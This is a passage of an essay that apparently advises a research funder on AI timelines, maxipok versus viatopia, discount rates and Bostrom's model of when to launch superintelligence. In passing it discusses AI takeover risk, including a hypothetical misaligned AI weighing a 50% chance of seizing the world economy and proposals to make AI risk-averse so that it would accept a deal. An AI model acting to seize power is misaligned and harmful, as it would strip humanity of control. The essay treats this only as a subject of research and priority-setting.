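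It is hard to say how likely the help is to come. Very capable AI might do an enormous amount of research, and 90% may be too low for a question that won't come up until long after that. But AI could become excellent at engineering while remaining poor at philosophy or strategy. The company that owns the best system might not let outsiders use it, or might not care about the question. An answer may also be needed years before the decision if many people have to understand and accept it. For most questions, these possibilities seem serious enough to keep the chance below 99%, and even at 99% the discount would be only half the full hundredfold.

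The director should also consider what the world would be like if the help didn't arrive. People might be confused and badly prepared, so good research could matter more. If it mattered three times as much as it would if the help arrived, then at even odds the discount would shrink from about 2 to about 1.3. But events might also move too fast for anyone to use the research, and the project would then lose most of its remaining value. The arithmetic can't show which is more likely, but it does imply that she should design the project for the case in which no help arrives, because that is when she will need it.

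### Leaving unfinished work for AI researchers

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that the possibility of AI help can be a reason to start research early, as well as a reason to wait. (A "timeline" here is the time someone expects to pass before AI reaches some level of capability.) If AI takes over research soon, people will be better able to direct it towards work they already partly understand, even work that human researchers would have needed decades to finish. Without that early research, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what is worth pursuing.

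The main example is agent foundations, theoretical work on what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. It is further from practical use than research into the inner workings of today's language models. On this argument, the less time is left, the more important it becomes to turn such theory into clear questions that an AI researcher could pick up.

A commenter on the essay accepted that a future AI researcher would do better with a half-finished paper than with nothing, but estimated that short timelines probably make deep theory about ten times less useful in practice. Working on theory also takes time away from the safety of existing systems, and a mistaken theory might send the AI researchers in the wrong direction. The commenter also suspected that theorists liked the argument because it let them continue their current work. The factor of ten is only a guess, but the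 commenter is right to compare theory with other uses of the time, a comparison missing from the essay's argument.

Other commenters disagreed about whether anyone would do the work. One thought that AI companies would assign their systems only to agendas their leaders respected, so researchers should work on being credible and widely understood. Another replied that people outside the companies could use publicly available models, as they do today. A third pointed out that companies might stop selling access to their best systems, for instance because criminals could use them for cyberattacks. If progress was fast by then, even a 90-day delay in access could leave outsiders with much weaker models.

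The argument changes how the director should want a project to end. A theorist who expects to hand over in two years should write down the open problems, what has already failed, and how to tell a correct answer from a plausible one. The last matters a lot because an AI that is good at persuading people may produce convincing mistakes. The theorist should also put off work that is mostly engineering, because that will probably become easy first.

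One commenter's example, research on ageing, contrasts with MacAskill and Moorhouse's drug candidates because it depends heavily on following people for many years. AI might analyse the results in an afternoon, but it couldn't collect blood samples that nobody took at the time. So the director could pay for the long-running study now and postpone the search for drugs, although both are medical research and AI would help with both.

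### Which arrival date should the director plan for?

A ten-year study is a poor choice if the transition comes in two years. Many people conclude that research should mainly prepare for the shortest plausible timeline, because fewer people are ready for it and an AI takeover seems more likely if the transition comes that soon.

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Taylor argue that this leaves out too much. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They define "leverage" as how much good someone can expect to do if a given date is right. A funder also needs to know how likely each date is.

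The 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios differ in who leads, how used to AI institutions are, and how quickly capabilities rise. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely leads, governments have barely adopted AI, and capabilities then rise quickly. By 2035, AI at today's level has had a decade to spread, so institutions are more used to it, and China might lead. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and the final acceleration is probably slower. MacAskill and Taylor expect a later acceleration to be slower partly because whatever makes AI progress harder both delays the acceleration and slows it once it begins.

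They then separate two ways of improving the long-run future: raising P, the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and raising V, the value of the future if people avoid one. If a takeover counts as zero, the expected value is P × V. A small increase in P adds that increase multiplied by V, so preventing a takeover is worth more when the future it protects is better. An increase in V, perhaps from making coups harder, adds that increase multiplied by P, so this work is worth more when a takeover is less likely.

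To compare V across the dates, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them. Each probability is conditional on civilisation having avoided a takeover and passed the tests listed above it. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
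| No other catastrophe does lasting damage | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough power goes to people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and strike good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future (V) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's estimates make the future 29% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and MacAskill's make it 54% more valuable. On his figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by more than about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good there. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. With that correction, her 2035 future is about 75% better than her 2045 one, and not 93% better as the note has it.)

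MacAskill and Taylor conclude that people who know the field and can start work on takeover risk immediately should probably focus on short timelines. They think funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027. With more time, funders can train researchers, launch organisations and perhaps eventually hire large numbers of AI workers. They suggest that people who want to improve the future in other ways should tentatively focus on timelines of ten or more years, where a takeover looks less likely.

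Growth strengthens the funders' case. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, resources would multiply by between 2.1 and 6 from 2027 to 2035, and by between 5.6 and about 56 from 2027 to 2045. The highest figure requires growth of 25% a year for all 18 years. By then, governments and other donors would probably be funding the same work, leaving fewer good opportunities for each dollar.

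The numbers are much less solid than they look. Taylor calls several of hers "illegible guesses". MacAskill's values for V are much lower than hers, mainly because he thinks it far less likely that people with good enough values will hold enough power. Both rank 2035 first, but they worked on the note together and relied on many of the same considerations, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The ranking also depends heavily on their view that extreme concentration of power is much more likely if China leads than if the United States does. That view lowers the value of the later dates, and someone who thinks the two countries are more alike would get a different ranking. Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have put the shortest timeline first on another day. They think the general point, that one should consider V as well as P, matters more than the figures.

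The table can't capture another good argument for preparing for short timelines. If a team prepares for 2027 and nothing happens, it still has trained people, working relationships and results that it can use in 2035, whereas a team preparing for 2045 may have nothing ready if the transition comes in 2027. Forethought agrees that work for early dates builds a community which can later turn to other problems. But some projects take years, such as building up AI safety research in China or helping a junior politician reach high office. If everyone postpones these until the short timeline has failed to happen, they will lose the years of work that would have made them worthwhile.

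The director also has to consider how likely each scenario is. Suppose, for illustration, that she thinks arrival around 2035 is twice as likely as arrival by the end of 2027. A project to prevent takeover would then have to reduce the risk 2.6 times as much in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures, or 3.1 times as much on MacAskill's, before she should plan for 2027. Most new projects couldn't do that because the end of 2027 is less than fifteen months away, but three people who could start immediately might.

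### What forecasters and today's AI can tell her

Forecasts don't narrow the date much. Ord, now a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded on 2 July 2026. He defines transformative AI as AI that is capable of taking over the world and at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. He chose such a demanding definition to estimate the deadline for finishing alignment work. He also said that he couldn't rule out arrival in nine months, a figure he associated with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and he takes arrival after 2040 seriously.

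That range runs from before the director could hire anyone to long after her scholar's grant ends. The survey median that Ord quoted in 2014 was 2040, only two years later than his own median today, though the survey asked about roughly human-level AI and he is forecasting something more drastic. Twelve years of the period he planned for have passed, so by his own reasoning the balance should have moved towards specialist research. His uncertainty about the date keeps it from moving all the way. (Whether forecasters deserve much trust at this distance is a separate question.)

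The most useful evidence for a short timeline would be AI that already does AI research well. Such AI could improve the systems that do the research, and progress might speed up sharply. Ord thinks this probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he finds one credible enough to prepare for. He thinks much depends on what kind of work AI progress requires. If researchers mostly make small changes and keep whatever works, AI may soon be able to take over the research. But progress may instead depend on rare new ideas, such as the original idea of learning with networks of simple connected units, and as of July he had not seen models produce anything comparable.

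He was impressed that AI had disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. But humans had chosen the question, and he doubted that the systems could tell which questions were interesting or invent a new theory in which to ask them. In ordinary use, he expects at least one blatant error per hour of conversation, plus others that only a specialist would notice. This is one person's impression, and impressions of AI go out of date within months.

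AI companies can see much more of their own systems' research than Ord can, but a company that reports what share of its research AI performs has usually chosen the measure and done the measuring itself, and it has a product to sell. AI can also write most of the code for an experiment while people still decide which experiments to run. Choosing the experiments matters more to the director, because she wants to know when AI could take over a question from her scholar. She could learn more by giving the best available system one of the scholar's questions and asking a space lawyer to mark the answer without telling the lawyer where it came from.

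Ord also doubts that a superintelligence in a data centre could do every job immediately. He compares it to a brilliant graduate who has never worked anywhere. It might still have to learn how a particular company runs, earn people's trust, and live through events that haven't happened yet. He guesses that this would take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. Legal theory would presumably be near the short end of that range and treaty negotiation nearer the long end, which is another reason to begin with the negotiators.

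He doesn't think such wide uncertainty lets people pick whichever date suits them. He told Wiblin that short-timeline work has advantages because it is more concrete, more neglected, and aimed at the period when society is least prepared. But he rejects the advice that everyone should work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. For example, building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important project if it were ten years away.

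Ord would rather have people specialise in different dates, so that together they cover the range of possibilities. The director therefore needs to know which dates other funders are planning for. If most of them are preparing for a transition in the next two years, a grant that produces useful results in 2038 may add more than another urgent one, even if she thinks an early transition is somewhat more likely.

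## What does a picture of a good future add to a list of dangers?

After choosing a date, the director still has to decide what the research should achieve by then. She could list the disasters that would ruin the future and fund work that makes them less likely. She could also ask what a good future would need and fund some of that.

### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed a rule of thumb, maxipok, for people who start from the disasters. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Someone who follows it doesn't need to know which okay outcome is best. Maxipok differs from planning for the worst case, which is always extinction because nobody can rule out every disaster. Bostrom points out that people who planned only for extinction would have reason to just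 enjoy the present.

His disasters include more than sudden extinction, which he calls a "bang". In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop into a posthuman civilisation. In a "shriek", they do, but that civilisation achieves only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything people value.

The research and policy that Bostrom drew from this survey are mostly defensive:

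- Study particular existential risks in detail, along with the ethics and the methods for estimating them.
- Work out how countries could share the cost of reducing these risks.
- Map the asteroids and comets that come near the Earth.
- Have experts review potentially dangerous physics experiments in advance.
- Improve disease monitoring, antidotes and plans for emergency quarantine.
- Develop protective technology before the dangerous technology it protects against.

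Bostrom calls the last item differential technological development. In biotechnology, for example, it means promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying weapons. In 2002 he also wanted superintelligence to be developed early, because it could help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanobots. Someone who follows maxipok but fears superintelligence more than nanobots could want it delayed, so the rule doesn't produce a ranking until somebody estimates the risks.

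His case for maxipok is that these disasters are, taken together, fairly likely and that the loss would be enormous. But the size of the loss depends on how much risk remains even if we avoid them. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, describes a simple model in which every century carries the same risk, r. In that model, reducing this century's risk can't be worth more than v/r, where v is the value of a single century. At a risk of 20% per century, the limit is five centuries' worth of value, because a later disaster would probably destroy what people had saved. The argument for maxipok is therefore strongest if the danger is high now and will be low later.

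### Are surviving futures roughly equal?

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) objects that following maxipok may make the future worse. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also entrench authoritarian control, which would reduce the value of civilisation at all later times by 5%.

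Under maxipok, people should choose the world government because it raises the chance of survival from 0.99 to 1. But suppose it also lowers the value of a surviving future from 1 to 0.95. The expected value is then 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without the world government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it. MacAskill and Assadi split this change of −0.04 into an "existential impact" of +0.01, which comes from changing the chance of survival, and a "trajectory impact" of −0.05, which comes from changing how good a surviving future is.

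The example is invented, and it works only if the damage lasts indefinitely, which many people doubt. Still, a defender of maxipok needs a reason to think such cases are rare. Bostrom's reason is that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. If it is true, the only way to improve the long-run future much is to make a very good future more likely.

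One argument for Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation will eventually work out what is best and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change his mind. Great wealth might help, because people who have everything they want for themselves may spend the rest on moral goals. But they might also spend it on building endless temples to their god, or on trying to be richer than everyone else.

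Another argument is that the future can only be so good, and that most surviving civilisations will get close to that limit. MacAskill and Assadi find this intuitive. They describe a future of a hundred billion happy, free people without war or environmental destruction, and say they wouldn't accept a 99.9% chance of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of anything better. But they object that a future full of suffering seems to keep getting worse as it gets bigger, so surviving futures could still range from wonderful to terrible.

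Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, because a civilisation would then either find that use or achieve very little by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, which suggests that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure does too.

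Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, different groups may divide the future's resources between them. Suppose one group controls 30% of all resources and uses them in the best way, while the others achieve almost nothing. The future then reaches about 30% of its potential, and a treaty that raised the group's share to 31% would improve it without preventing any disaster. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, replied that this argument requires a few large groups. With a vast number of groups, successes and failures would average out, and the total would be hard to influence.

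Other comments defended maxipok more directly. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so a few counterexamples can't refute it. A critic would have to show that people would do more good by following some other practical rule. Most lasting mistakes might also reduce the future's value by over 90%, in which case they would already count as existential disasters, and anyone following maxipok would be trying to prevent them. The point about rules of thumb seems right. The claim about lasting mistakes is a hunch, and the disagreement depends largely on whether it is correct.

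### Multiplying survival by flourishing

MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) applies the same calculation as MacAskill and Taylor's P × V to every kind of existential catastrophe, not only AI takeover. It multiplies S, for surviving this century without such a catastrophe, by F, for flourishing if people survive.

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) gives an example in which the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future reaches only 10% of the best feasible value. The improvements below are invented.

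| | S | F | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Survival becomes more likely | 90% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| The surviving future becomes twice as good | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |

Halving the risk of catastrophe, from 20% to 10%, adds 0.01 to expected value, while doubling the value of a future in which civilisation survives, from 10% to 20%, adds 0.08. Raising that value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk completely.

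The table doesn't show how hard each improvement would be. From the starting point, each percentage point of F adds 0.008 and each point of S adds 0.001, so the director should prefer work on survival if her money would raise S by more than eight times as many points as it would raise F. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* concedes that flourishing is probably the less tractable problem, but considers it larger and more neglected. A commenter in *Discussion Thread*, a forum debate on this choice, suspected that improving the future was not much less tractable than preventing extinction. This is hard to settle because, although the director can count the asteroids a telescope finds, she can't check whether a grant has raised F from 10% to 10.1%.

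The 10% also implies a strong value judgement, that surviving for certain is only as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Someone who would prefer certain survival to this gamble should choose a higher F. If F starts at 80%, raising either number by ten percentage points adds the same 0.08.

The model also assumes that F is positive. If surviving futures contained more suffering than happiness on average, making survival more likely would make things worse. A single decision can also change both F and the chance of survival, as in the world government example. The welfare of people alive now barely affects the total, which is a serious objection to the model for anyone who thinks their welfare should have special weight.

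### Utopia, protopia and viatopia

Someone who wants to raise F needs an idea of what would make a surviving future better. A utopian describes an ideal society and works towards it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that this tends to lead to repression. Reason alone can't settle which ideal is right, so people with rival ideals end up fighting or silencing one another. Rebuilding a whole society also hurts many people, and planners who ignore complaints about the upheaval will miss those that reveal a mistake. Since everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. The project may also take so long that people stop wanting the ideal before they reach it.

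Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering". He thought reformers should find and fight the worst and most urgent evils, using changes small enough to learn from and correct. People can agree that hunger is bad even if they disagree about the perfect life. The futurist Kevin Kelly later called a similar outlook "protopia".

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill accepts much of the case against utopias. He points out that past generations' ideal societies often look dystopian now, and he expects later generations to find ours abhorrent. But he doubts that fixing one problem at a time will be enough during a transition to superintelligence, because many huge problems will arrive together and people will have to choose among them. They might have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. If they looked only at the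 most urgent problem, they might choose a quick benefit over long-term flourishing.

Popper's method also depends on being able to correct mistakes. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error is futile against existential risks, because the first error could be impossible to correct. The argument also applies to other permanent mistakes.

MacAskill's alternative is viatopia, a stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where they should be going. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, another version of the essay, defines viatopia more exactly in its notes, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile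 of how well things could go. With an 80% chance of survival, a surviving future would have to be worth at least 62.5% of the best one, compared with 10% in the example above.

A viatopia might have material abundance, advanced science, little risk of catastrophe and good ways of avoiding war. MacAskill models these on John Rawls's "primary goods", things that rational people want whatever else they want. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it.

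One proposal for such a society is the long reflection, which MacAskill and Ord promoted earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from calamity, then debate what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now avoids assuming this must take a long time, since superintelligence could do a lot of thinking quickly. Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" could be another version. In it, many communities pursue different ideals, nobody can impose theirs on the others, and anyone can leave.

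### Objections to viatopia

The idea of viatopia may be too vague to rank research if it covers arrangements as different as a single worldwide debate and a patchwork of independent communities. MacAskill complains that protopians can't say whether to speed AI up or slow it down, but his own list, which he calls provisional, includes both material abundance and low catastrophic risk, so it doesn't settle the question either. It also includes both openness and stability, which conflict whenever people want to change the rules. Until somebody says how much of one good to give up for another, two funders could both aim at viatopia and choose opposite projects.

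People may also refuse to agree on a picture of a good future. One reader told Forethought that if people were capable of a productive discussion about where to go, they would have had it already. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, is more hopeful, arguing that most people are content once their main needs are met, and that advanced AI could meet those needs while leaving room for careful reflection. Arel also notes that several heads of AI companies signed the 2017 Asilomar principles, which call for widely shared benefits and careful planning. But signing broad principles commits a company to little, and Arel admits that companies may talk about safety partly to look good.

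Maxipok has the advantage of being easier to agree on. As a commenter on *Against Maxipok* observed, America, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent.

Someone who trusts markets and free experiment could say that no shared picture is necessary, because firms, cities and countries can try different things and copy what works. Arel worries that this system would not cope if AI suddenly sped everything up, because addictive products and power-hungry organisations would grow along with the useful ones. Governments could deal with some of these problems separately, as Popper would want. But experiments also need protection. In Nozick's scheme, a rich community could make it very expensive to leave unless some authority prevented it. Research on how to create and restrain that authority should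 interest supporters of markets as much as supporters of viatopia.

In Wiblin's interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill compares viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention. He wants people to agree on a way of making decisions that leaves room for experiment, without fixing the outcome. But the people who design a process can build an outcome into it, whether or not they mean to. The Constitution protected slavery, which Americans abolished only after a civil war.

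### The research each picture suggests

| Approach | What the director would ask | What she might fund |
|---|---|---|
| Maxipok | What could end or ruin the future? | Asteroid tracking, pandemic defences, preventing AI takeover |
| Utopia | How can people build and keep the ideal society? | Detailed designs for its economy and laws |
| Protopia | What is the worst problem now? | Trials of remedies for lost jobs or online fraud |
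| Viatopia | What would help people find and choose a very good future? | AI character, digital minds, tools for collective reasoning, institutional design |

Most of the projects in the last row also appear in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill's list of high-priority areas besides AI takeover and engineered pandemics.

An AI system's character is its personality and dispositions. MacAskill told Wiblin that AI will probably advise heads of state, run militaries and do most of the world's work, while a handful of people in a few companies decide how it behaves. MacAskill wants AI to have a character between complete obedience and having wholly its own goals. Such an AI would encourage people to reflect and to consider others, but wouldn't promote a particular moral view. Researchers could test what current systems do when a user playing a president asks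 for help in defying a court, or whether people reason better or worse after months of taking an AI's advice.

Researchers who study digital minds ask whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally and, if so, which rights they should have. MacAskill says almost nobody takes the subject seriously now, but he expects it to become mainstream within five years. Governments could err by allowing the mistreatment of vast numbers of beings, or by giving votes to software that feels nothing and that a company can copy a million times.

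Tools for collective reasoning, such as the director's decision tools, would help a society notice what is happening, argue about it and reach better decisions. Forethought (2026) has published several pieces on these tools and on institutional questions, including whether countries should build advanced AI together.

MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by America alone, because any single democracy might become authoritarian but a whole coalition is unlikely to. If five countries each had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so would be only about 0.03%. But the chances aren't independent, since the same AI could help would-be dictators in every country. A joint project might also be wrecked if just one or two members became authoritarian. How many such members a coalition could withstand is a good question for research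 on institutions.

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill expects many of his suggestions to prove misguided or even harmful. The director should therefore give small grants to test an idea before paying anyone to promote it.

### Does viatopia change the ranking?

Some of this research would help with survival anyway. MacAskill suggests making AI systems risk averse, so that one with bad goals would rather accept a deal than attempt a takeover. He imagines an AI with a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars. If it valued every dollar equally, people would have to offer it more than $500 trillion to stop it from trying. A risk-averse AI might settle for far less. The director could justify this research on AI character by maxipok alone.

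For other projects, the approach matters a lot. In this invented example, S starts at 80%, and each project costs the same.

| Project | Points added to S | Points added to F | Gain if F starts at 10% | Gain if F starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic defences | 1 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0080 |
| Tools for collective reasoning | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.0048 |
| Laws for digital minds | 0 | 0.3 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |

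Under maxipok, only the points added to S count, so pandemic defences come first and laws for digital minds last. If the director counts the points added to both S and F, that order reverses when F starts at 10% but stays the same when F starts at 80%.

All of this comes from counting F, which she could do without knowing about viatopia. Viatopia makes a further difference when she compares two ways of raising F. If she were confident in a moral theory, she might pay researchers to build it into AI systems, but as a viatopian she would rather fund ways for people to find out if the theory is wrong.

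She would also think differently about power. MacAskill told Wiblin that many people who worry about existential risk want a very small number of actors, perhaps only one, to guide humanity through the dangerous period. He disagrees, because a single ruler would probably have the wrong values and would have no equals to argue with. A director who shared his view would fund research on joint control even if it made survival slightly less likely.

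Part of the disagreement is about how to define existential risk. Bostrom's definition covers any permanent and drastic loss of potential. If a future worth 10% of the best one counts as a drastic loss, it belongs in his categories of "shrieks" or "whimpers", and research on digital minds could have been on his list from the start. *Against Maxipok* reserves the term for catastrophes roughly as bad as extinction, so many more losses fall outside the rule. The director can avoid this argument by estimating the loss directly.

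The asteroid grant would change in substance. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space, and clauses that would make major treaties lapse unless governments renewed them. So the director might still hire the legal scholar, but instead of deciding who should own an asteroid, he would work out how governments could postpone that decision and prevent the first mining company from settling it in the meantime.

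## How should near-term disruption be weighed against long-term flourishing?

While the director is considering the asteroid grant, a labour economist asks her for the same amount of money to study how governments could support people who lose their jobs to AI. His results could help people within a few years, whereas the legal scholar's might mostly benefit people who won't be born for centuries.

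The director's advisers could favour the economist for unrelated reasons, and it would take a different argument to change each adviser's mind. One might think that people who don't exist yet count for less, or for nothing. Another might count everyone equally but doubt that a grant made now can improve the distant future. A third might say that the grants don't conflict, because a society that copes well with lost jobs will also write better treaties.

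### Do future people count equally?

*Astronomical waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that advanced technology could let a vast number of people live happily across the reachable universe, so every year of delay in settling it loses a great many possible happy lives. It concludes that a utilitarian who counts all those lives should still focus on safety rather than speed. If civilisation could flourish in space for a billion years, raising the chance of ever getting there by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of that future in expectation, as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose.

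On this view, the economist's project can hardly compete unless it also improves the long-run future. Someone who finds that unacceptable can apply a discount rate, which makes a benefit count for less the later it arrives. Discounting at 1% a year divides a benefit 500 years away by 1.01<sup>500</sup>, or about 145, and discounting at 3% divides it by about 2.6 million. An official in 1526 who discounted lives at 3% would have chosen to save one contemporary over 2.6 million people in 2026.

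Discounting a future benefit is easy to defend when later generations may be richer and need the money less, or when the benefit may never arrive. Many philosophers object only to pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad suggests that people who resist giving the far future so much weight may not need pure time preference, because a high risk of extinction already makes distant benefits uncertain. The size of this effect depends on how far away the benefit is. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, its chance of lasting another 500 years would be about 33%, so the expected value of a benefit at that date would be divided by about three. The expected value of a benefit 10,000 years away would be divided by about five billion.

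### What if only existing people count?

A more drastic alternative is a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this view and asks when people should launch superintelligence. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive now will die without some great medical advance.

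His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as safe from death as a healthy 20-year-old is today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability p of failure, launching gives people more expected years if

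(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then lets people delay launch while safety research reduces the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, though about one existing person in 40 dies each year they wait. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, and if it starts at 20%, about eight months. In both cases the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because after that the loss from another year's deaths would outweigh the gain from another year's research.

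Discounting greatly lowers the acceptable risk, because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as one of 40 years, and the highest acceptable risk in the simple model falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, that limit would rise to about 72%.

Bostrom also expects safety research to advance rapidly just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that stage and then pausing before full release, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, with a 20% risk at the start of the pause, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by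 moving the work into secret military projects.

This gives the director some research to fund even if she ignores future people. She could pay for better safety tests and for work on how to make companies act on the results. Medical research could also matter, by giving safety research more time. If a treatment that slowed ageing by 90% were to arrive within five years without superintelligence, people could wait 50 years for superintelligence at a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years.

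### How far can the 2026 model be trusted?

Jan Kulveit (lead author, *Gradual Disempowerment*) objected that Bostrom's model leaves out much of what existing people want, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people love their parents too, which is a reason to hurry, and that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. The second reply is weak, because a model of existing people's interests shouldn't leave out one of their strongest wishes.

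It isn't clear how strongly people want humanity to continue. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another was confident that almost any politician would call worldwide infertility catastrophic, even if everyone alive could still live happily.

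Wanting humanity to survive makes little difference to the simple model on its own. If someone cares as much about humanity's survival as about the rest of her own life, and believes humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence, the highest risk she should accept falls from 97% to about 94%. If she also discounts the future at 3%, her concern for humanity's survival lowers it from 44% to 28%. The 97% figure therefore comes mostly from valuing 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40 years, which many people wouldn't do.

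A commenter also argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now. This overstates the problem, since under the simple model the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is above about 3%, and medieval alchemy had no such chance. But if an earlier generation had faced such odds, the model would have given no weight to anyone born since.

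The average also leaves out how gains and losses are distributed. Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% about 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 42, so the simple model would approve it, although almost everyone would reject it. Even in less extreme cases, people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than healthy young people do.

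Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use an economic model and reach nearly the opposite answer to Bostrom's. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might give up transformative AI altogether if the risk couldn't be eliminated. This result changes only if people's wellbeing can keep rising without limit as they get richer, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. They weigh extinction risk against faster economic growth, whereas Bostrom weighs it mainly against much longer lives, which probably explains part of the difference.

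In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom says he was working out what one moral view implies, and that it isn't the view he would endorse all things considered. The paper is therefore compatible with his 2003 essay, which *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes as the origin of the case for slowing AI. The change of emphasis could still affect policy, because people who want to speed AI up can now quote him too.

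### Does a safer period follow the transition?

Someone who counts future people equally may still prefer the economist's project. Thorstad uses Ord's constant-risk model, mentioned earlier, to argue that a high risk of extinction can make reducing that risk less valuable than it seems.

With a value of v and a risk of r in every century, humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)² of surviving the next one as well, and so on. The expected value of the future is

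v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose research cuts this century's risk by a fraction f but changes nothing later. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival secures this century's value and everything after it, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The research is therefore worth

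fr × v/r = fv

Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. A higher risk gives researchers more to remove but leaves less of a future to save, and these effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. (The limit of v/r given earlier is looser because it ignores the chance people already have of surviving.)

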